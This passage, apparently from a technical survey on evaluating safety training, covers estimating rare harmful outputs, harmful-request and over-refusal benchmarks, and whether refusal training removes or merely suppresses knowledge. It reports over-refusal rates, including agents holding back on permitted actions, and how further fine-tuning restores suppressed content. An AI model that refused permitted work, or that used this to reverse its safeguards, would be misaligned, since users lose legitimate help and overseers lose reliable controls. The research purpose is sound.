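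Here $k$ is the number of samples, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds answer $y_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. In one variant, the unsafe version writes only the first tokens and the original model completes the answer, so the ratio depends only on those first tokens.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a compliant opening has a probability of 0.5 in the unsafe version and 0.0005 in the original. Each harmful answer with this opening then counts as 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001. If 200 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful answers with this opening, the estimated probability of such an answer from the original is 200 × 0.001/500 = 0.0004. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original would have an 82% chance of finding none.

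The estimates by Angell and colleagues generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors carry over into the estimates. If the unsafe version hardly ever writes some kind of harmful answer that the original does write, the estimate will usually be too low. Some published estimates are as small as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples.

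Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. It was 19% when the question was how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the whole topic, and tests for rare harmful answers should include rewordings.

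Another approach breaks a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its method scores how close each case comes to the harmful output and estimates the chance of reaching each score level from the one before. If there are five levels and one in ten cases passes each level after reaching it, the final probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, but no step involves an event rarer than 1 in 10. The paper also proposes a better way to evaluate such estimates against known values, because ordinary error measures are unreliable when the true probabilities are tiny.

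### Benchmarks for harmful requests

A developer can take prompts from public benchmarks instead of writing them. Preference-training studies often use AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which are general collections of harmful requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa used all three along with a smaller set, Malicious Instruct. StrongREJECT has its own judge, built to score each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Other benchmarks cover a single field, as RMCBench and MalwareBench do for malicious code.

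Studies usually report the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on the benchmark. Tian and colleagues tested their five original models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks with the same judge. The average rate was 31% on 198 tasks from HarmBench, 59% on RMCBench's 178 tasks and 66% on MalwareBench's 215.

The threshold for "harmful" also varies. Tian and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful, although a 3 means that the model engaged with the request without clearly severe harm. Angell and colleagues counted StrongREJECT scores of at least 0.75. Studies also handle unusable answers differently. Tian and colleagues counted them as failed attacks, so a model that produced only nonsense would have had an attack success rate of 0%. Cherednichenko and Klypa reported the quality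 of ordinary answers alongside the attack success rate, which makes it possible to detect such a model.

Another problem is that developers draw training prompts from the same benchmarks that others use for testing. Razin and colleagues trained on SORRY-Bench, for example, and Tian and colleagues took the eight safety prompts for their defence from AdvBench. Both kept their test prompts separate, but a developer starting from somebody else's model may not know which prompts it was trained on. A benchmark of direct requests with one answer each can also leave several models too close together to rank, as with the greedy StrongREJECT scores between 0% and 2%.

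### Benchmarks for over-refusal

XSTest, the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. The prompts are worded like unsafe requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts, also in ten categories. According to Weidener and colleagues, OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

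In August 2026, Jordan ran prompts from ten public benchmarks on six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. These sets therefore do little to distinguish good models, though they can still reveal a training run that went wrong. In the study by Tian and colleagues, the five original models fully refused an average of 4.3% of XSTest prompts. After the harmful fine-tuning without a defence, that average rose to 59%, even though the same models gave harmful answers to 95% of harmful coding requests. This combination is hard to explain, and it shows that the two rates need to be measured separately.

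Scores from different studies are rarely comparable. Tian and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 6.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Zhao and colleagues reported 40.9% on XSTest for the original Llama-3-8B. The models differ, but the rate also depends on the judge and on what counts as a refusal. Tian and colleagues counted only full refusals, reported partial ones separately and left unusable answers out of the total.

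Some newer benchmarks test for both kinds of error. RefusalBench contains 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 groups of three. Each group sets the same task for a harmless, a borderline and a potentially dangerous protein, so differences in refusals within a group reflect the protein's risk rather than the type of task. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models, with three judges voting on each answer.

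Weidener and colleagues tested models on biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. They used Youden's J to measure how well each model distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones. The score rises with refusals of dangerous prompts and falls with refusals of harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Nine of 18 models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no label can't capture. Biology is a narrow field with unusually strict safeguards, so these rankings may not carry over to other subjects.

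*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests how well agents (models that take actions as well as write answers) decide whether to proceed with an action or hold back. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Accuracy alone is not enough here either, because a program that always proceeded would get 52.8% of the cases right while making every possible dangerous error.

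### Reading the measures together

No single pattern in the results proves its cause, but some combinations make one explanation much more likely than others.

| Pattern after training | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Margin grows, refusal rate falls | Likelihood displacement, possibly towards harmful completions | Sample answers and compare all four masses |
| Chosen refusals lose log probability, harmful completions become rarer | Probability has moved to other refusals or to safety advice | Read a sample of the safe answers |
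| Bare refusals fall, safety advice rises | The model now redirects instead of declining | Look for usable harmful details in the advice |
| Harmful completions fall, "other" rises | Evasive answers or a damaged model | Test the quality of ordinary answers |
| Refusals rise equally on harmful and harmless prompts | A general tendency to refuse, without better discrimination | Compare matched harmful and harmless prompts |
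| Refusal openings are likely, harmful completions remain common | Answers start as refusals and then comply | Judge complete answers |
| Two judges disagree on whether refusals rose | The style of the answers has changed | Label answers from both models by hand |
| Greedy answers are all safe, a few of several thousand samples are flagged | Rare harmful completions or false alarms | Read every flagged answer |

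## Testing whether the model still knows what it declines to say

A model that refuses every harmful request in a test might still be able to produce what it withholds. In that case, training has only suppressed the content by making the model unlikely to say it. If training had removed the content, the model would have to learn it again before it could produce it. The difference matters most when other people can train the model further, because further training can quickly reverse suppression.

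### What would count as removal

Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget particular material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, call it successful if the model then behaves like one retrained from scratch without that material. A developer can use the same standard to tell whether training has removed knowledge or only suppressed it, by comparing the trained model with a control that learned everything else but never saw the material. If the trained model does better than the control on a fair test of the material, some of the knowledge remains. Equal results on every test are evidence of removal, although an untried test could still show a difference.

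A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have answered, because a model can decline a question either way. Suppose two models refuse 98% of the time to say where a certain author was born, and only the first had her biography in its training data and learned it. When they answer, the first names the right city 90% of the time and the second 1% of the time. In 1,000 samples, each model answers about 20 times. The first is right about 18 times, while the second is probably never right. If training had raised both refusal rates to 99.99%, a sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of containing no answers, and the two models would look the same. These numbers are invented, but preference training could plausibly produce such a case, since its ideal solution leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged.

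Models with similar refusal rates can also differ in how they respond to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. After SFT, their refusal rates were within a few points of each other, but after the same DPO recipe, the version labelled "safety" refused significantly more often than four of the other five.

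### Weights that barely moved

Researchers can look for suppressed abilities by comparing a model's weights before and after training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to stop GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, from writing toxic text such as insults and obscenities. They then examined how its weights had changed.

Each layer of the model contains a block of 4,096 neurons. A neuron $i$ has two lists of weights, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. If $h$ is the internal activity that reaches the block, the block adds

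$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \varphi(h \cdot k_i)$$

to that activity, where $\varphi$ is a fixed function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The key determines when the neuron becomes active. The value determines what an active neuron contributes, which makes some words more likely and others less.

To find the values that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They used 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 values whose directions were closest to the probe's. The words these values promoted most strongly were largely swear words and insults.

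DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Yet all the weights, including the toxic values, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic neurons were less active because small changes across many layers had moved the activity $h$ away from the region that activates them.

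Small shifts can together switch a neuron off. For example, suppose $\varphi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and $h \cdot k_i$ is 0.8. Training lowers 100 components of $h$ by 0.01 each, and the key has a weight of 1 on all of them. Then $h \cdot k_i$ falls by 1, to −0.2, and the activation drops from 0.8 to zero, so the neuron no longer contributes anything, although its key and value are unchanged.

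Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they confirmed that the trained model could still write such text.

### A more diffuse explanation

That account assumed that a small set of toxic neurons was responsible for most of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this assumption on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and left the other neurons alone. If the toxic neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did under DPO.

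| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons changed | Original with four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 2.5% in Gemma. Most of the effect came from small shifts throughout the network. A neuron with activation $m_i$ and value vector $v_i$ contributes $m_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$ to toxicity, where $w$ is the probe's direction. Training can lower this contribution by reducing the activation of a neuron whose value vector points towards $w$, or by raising the activation of one whose value vector points away from it. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that lowered toxicity into these two kinds,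 then split each by whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives the four groups in the last column.

Changing all four groups of neurons reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. The excess isn't surprising, because the groups contain every neuron that lowered toxicity, just over half of the total, and leave out those that raised it. The groups show how widely the change is spread more than they identify a mechanism. The altered models also scored lower than the DPO models on overlap with real Wikipedia text, so some of the drop in toxicity may reflect poorer writing.

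In the later study, the values still had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals, so the evidence that DPO leaves toxic weights in place has held up on newer models. But a tendency to swear is different from knowledge of a fact, and many small changes could together make a fact irretrievable even if each weight barely changes.

### Refusal directions before and after training

In models that already refuse, researchers can study the mechanism of refusal itself. They average a model's internal activity $h$ over a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $S$ of harmless ones, and subtract:

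$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

The result is called the refusal direction, because shifting the activity along it changes how often the model refuses.

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether a direction found before preference training still influences refusal afterwards. They estimated the direction from each SFT model with 800 prompts, then measured its influence on the preference-trained models with 200 other prompts. If the direction lost influence, refusal might no longer depend on a single direction, or the direction might have rotated. To distinguish these possibilities, they also estimated a new direction from each preference-trained model.

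After ordinary DPO, the old direction still worked in all four model families, usually about as well as the fresh one. But DPO lowered the models' average safety scores by 4 to 14 points, so it presumably changed how readily harmful prompts activate the refusal mechanism.

The one exception was a variant of DPO that altered the model's internal activity during training to strengthen what it learned about refusal. In models trained this way, both directions were less effective at moving the model towards compliance. Preference training can therefore change the mechanism, although ordinary DPO largely preserved it.

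*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found similar continuity across OLMo's published checkpoints. The same kind of estimate gave no working refusal direction for the base model but did give one after SFT, and its orientation hardly changed through DPO and reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, so some continuity is expected, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

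A stable refusal direction is consistent with suppression but doesn't establish it, because a model could keep its mechanism for declining and lose the knowledge it declines to share, or the reverse.

### Different training, different mechanisms

The mechanism also depends on how a model first learns to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reference model. They didn't test DPO. Both kinds of SFT used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset.

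In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the one from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72 in the late layers.

Nguyen and colleagues then measured how much individual components affected refusal by transferring their activity between runs on harmful and harmless prompts. The strongest effects were always in late layers, but in different components. In the Llama model trained with SFT, the largest effect came from one attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, a block of neurons in layer 31 had the largest effect. After ORPO, the effect was spread over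 several blocks. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly after both SFT and ORPO, so the architecture matters as well as the training method.

Different starting models may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Bhalla and colleagues, who found that refusal directions survived DPO. Nguyen and colleagues began with base models, so each method had to build a refusal mechanism, whereas Bhalla and colleagues applied DPO to models that already refused. Perhaps the first stage that teaches refusal shapes the mechanism and later preference training mostly reuses it, though neither study tests this.

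In almost every case, activity in the first layer already affected refusal, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as a sign that models acquire concepts of harm in pretraining. They cite a related 2025 study in which Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction but keeps the model's representations of knowledge.

### Multiple-choice questions

A direct way to test a model's knowledge is to ask for it in a form the model is unlikely to refuse. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, uses multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. The developer can compare the probabilities of the four option letters and ignore the probability of a refusal.

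Guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy $a$ is $k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

If guessing alone scores 25%, an accuracy of 70% implies that the model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. Small amounts of knowledge are hard to detect. A model that knows 5% of the answers has an expected score of 28.75%, which is 3.75 points above guessing, while the standard error near the guessing level on a 200-question test is 3.1 points.

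If the trained model scores clearly above the control, it still has some of the knowledge and can use it to answer multiple-choice questions. Scoring above the 25% expected from guessing isn't enough to show this, because general knowledge and clues in the wording help with some questions. A score no better than the control's is harder to interpret. Training may have removed the knowledge, taught the model to avoid correct options on certain subjects, or weakened its ability to handle the format.

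Łucki and colleagues found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge test fell from 64.4% to 27.9% after DPO, but much of the knowledge could still be recovered. A score close to guessing may therefore mean that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

Refusals can also rise sharply without a detectable change in accuracy. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained three vision-language models to decline questions when the image didn't contain the answer. SFT and ORPO raised the refusal rate on such questions to between 84% and 95%. DPO was less consistent, with rates of 31%, 40% and 89% in the three models. Accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge with images, did not detectably change.

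These refusals concerned missing evidence, not harm, and MMMU covers other subjects. The result shows that a model can learn to decline one kind of question without a broad loss of knowledge, but not what the model knew about the questions it declined. Up to a third of one model's answers combined a refusal with an attempt to answer, so even the refusal rate doesn't fully describe how the model responded.

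### Models that are harmless because they don't know

A model can appear safe on a benchmark of harmful requests because it lacks the knowledge to do harm. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility with 3,000 harmful requests that require specialist knowledge, 500 each from chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The main test covered 26 general-purpose models of 2025. The share of answers that broke safety policies ranged from 10.6% for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet to 87.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

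Jiang and colleagues found that most of the harmless answers resulted from successful safety training, though a few came from models that lacked the scientific knowledge. This suggests that most of the models that declined could have said something harmful.

The way they built the benchmark favours this result. They tried each candidate prompt on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, looking for terms and wordings that could draw a harmful answer from at least one. If no model gave a harmful answer to several questions about a term, they inferred that stronger models would probably either refuse or lack the knowledge, and excluded those prompts. Even fairly small models can therefore often answer the remaining requests. If the requests were for rarer knowledge, ignorance could account for more of the harmless answers.

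A model that knows little may still produce confident but wrong instructions, and a judge that looks for policy violations may count them as harmful. Ignorance then raises the rate of answers scored as harmful instead of lowering it.

Model size makes the two explanations easier to confuse. In the Gemma 3 family, the rate of harmful answers stayed roughly level from 1 to 12 billion parameters and rose slightly at 27 billion. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge had grown faster than safety training could restrain it. If they are right, a developer who applies the same refusal training to a larger model can't assume it will be equally safe, since the smaller model may have been safe partly because it knew less.

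### Reading answers from internal activity

A linear probe can look for knowledge without asking the model to say anything. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the probe takes the model's internal activity $h$ and estimates the probability of "yes" as

$$\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The developer fits $w$ and $b$ on questions with known answers, then tests the probe on different questions. Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe is of this type, although it identifies a property of a text rather than a fact about the world.

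High accuracy on new questions shows that the activity contains information about the answers, but the probe may have learned part of the link between the two during its own training. A linear probe on activity with 1,024 components, the size in GPT-2 medium, can usually fit any labels on up to 1,025 examples, so high accuracy on that few training questions is not evidence that the activity contains the answers. Even on new questions, the probe may be using a pattern it learned that holds across the subject, such as long technical options tending to be correct.

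Running the same probe on the control corrects for this. For example, if a probe answers 80% of new questions correctly from the activity of a model that refuses, and 72% from the activity of a control that never saw the material, only the 8-point difference is evidence of retained knowledge. Without the control, a developer would compare 80% with the 50% expected from guessing and greatly overestimate how much knowledge the model retained.

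A successful probe also doesn't show that the model would use the information. To be safe, the model must keep some information, because it has to recognise a dangerous request in order to decline it. A probe that detects whether a text is harmful should therefore work at least as well after refusal training as before. Only a probe for the withheld facts gives evidence about whether training removed them.

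If a probe fails to find the information, the model may still have it. The information may be at another layer, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. It may also be in the weights without appearing in the activations. Training left GPT-2's toxic value vectors in place but kept the model's activations from triggering them, and it could hide a fact from a probe in the same way.

### How quickly the material comes back

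A relearning test measures what happens when a model receives further training. A model that has lost the material should learn it about as slowly as one that never had it. If the control needs $n_0$ training steps to reach a certain accuracy and the tested model needs $n$, the share of the work it saves is

$$1 - \frac{n}{n_0}$$

If the control takes 60 steps and a model trained to refuse takes 5, that is 92% fewer steps, so the model probably still had much of the knowledge. If the model takes about as many steps as the control, that is the best single piece of evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the test can detect knowledge that the model neither expresses nor shows in its activity.

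Slow relearning does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Training that damages a model in general will slow its learning of everything, including material it partly remembers. The developer can rule out general damage by checking how fast the model and the one it is being compared with learn unrelated facts. A model that doesn't relearn the material under one kind of further training may also relearn it under another.

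A fair control needs similar preference training, because that training may have made the tested model quicker to learn any new style of answer. The control can't be trained on the same pairs, because their rejected answers contain the material it must never see, but it can be trained on pairs about another subject.

A true control is rarely practical for knowledge acquired in pretraining, because researchers would have to find every document that contains the material and pretrain a new model without them.

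### Invented authors

The TOFU benchmark avoids this problem by using invented authors. It contains 4,000 questions and answers, 20 for each of 200 authors. A model can learn about these authors only from TOFU's data, so fine-tuning a model without some of the authors is enough to produce a control.

Yoon and colleagues took a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on all 200 authors and tried to make it forget 10 of them. They compared four methods. In DPO, the chosen answer was an "I don't know" reply and the rejected answer was the true one. A simpler method used SFT on "I don't know" replies. The other two were unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the true answers. Negative preference optimisation only lowers the probability of the true answers, like the unlearning term in the dual objective DOOR.

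The main measure was how often a model gave an author's exact full name. DPO and the "I don't know" training suppressed the names in fewer steps than the unlearning methods did. But after a few steps of further training on data that didn't contain the names, the DPO and "I don't know" models gave almost all of them again. Models trained with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation also recovered some names, but fewer.

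For DPO, this is strong evidence of suppression, even though the comparison included no control. A model never trained on the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti would be very unlikely to produce it in full after further training that didn't mention it. The advantage of unlearning over DPO is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from only 10 authors' names. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may also be easier to hide or erase than facts repeated many times in pretraining.

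### Unlearning can suppress too

A lower rate of recovery doesn't show that the unlearning methods removed anything. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning mainly reduced the probability of the stock phrasing around a name, and reduced that of the name itself much less. In one test, the unlearned model could still supply the right name about 90% of the time. Refusal training has a similar weakness when it mainly affects the opening tokens.

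The cause was the uniform wording of the data. Nearly all the questions about names had the same form, and so did the answers, so training could raise the loss just by making that form unlikely. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the model supplied the name in only 30% of cases after 25 steps and in none after longer training. After 50 steps of unlearning, further training also did not bring the names back.

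That result is closer to removal, but the experiment lacks the comparison with a retrained model that the study's own definition requires. The experiment does show that the data can matter as much as the objective. Preference pairs with one stock refusal and similarly worded harmful completions may lead to the same shortcut, although the study did not vary the wording of DPO's pairs.

### Damage to other abilities

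Poor performance after training can also come from damage unrelated to the targeted material. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports DPO results on TOFU that show how severe this can be. In three tasks, a model had to forget some authors and remember the rest. The DPO runs included an extra term to protect what the model should remember. In the table, overlap measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output, and probability is the model's average probability for the tokens of the correct answer. Both run from 0 to 100.

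| TOFU task | Overlap, authors to keep | Overlap, authors to forget | Probability, authors to keep | Probability, authors to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88.7 | 36.3 | 96.6 | 84.0 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60.2 | 48.6 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.5 | 61.5 | 54.4 |

On the second and third tasks, the model almost stopped giving correct answers about any author, including those it was supposed to keep answering questions about. It rarely started a correct answer, but when given the earlier words of one, it still assigned the next token an average probability of about 50% to 60%. This looks more like a refusal that has spread to every author than like lost knowledge. However, some of that probability comes from words that repeat the question, so a control would be needed to show how much reflects knowledge of the authors.

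Other side effects are milder. In the toxicity experiments by Yang and colleagues, DPO raised Llama's log perplexity on Wikipedia text from 1.94 to 2.69. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, therefore more than doubled, from about 7 to about 15. GPT-2's log perplexity rose only from 3.08 to 3.15.

DPO can also improve abilities. In the four model families that Bhalla and colleagues studied, average accuracy on 17 tests of mathematics, logic and science rose by 3 to 12 points. Their preference data covered a wide range of tasks, whereas the TOFU pairs taught the model to say that it didn't know. The content of the pairs probably explains more of the difference than DPO itself does.

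A developer who finds a drop in hazardous knowledge should therefore test harmless knowledge from the same field. Suppose accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls from 60% to 30%. If accuracy on ordinary biology falls only from 70% to 67%, the loss is specific to hazardous knowledge, and the developer can use a relearning test to check whether that knowledge was removed or suppressed. If accuracy on ordinary biology falls from 70% to 38%, the model has become worse at biology questions in general, and the lower hazardous score is weak evidence of either removal or suppression.
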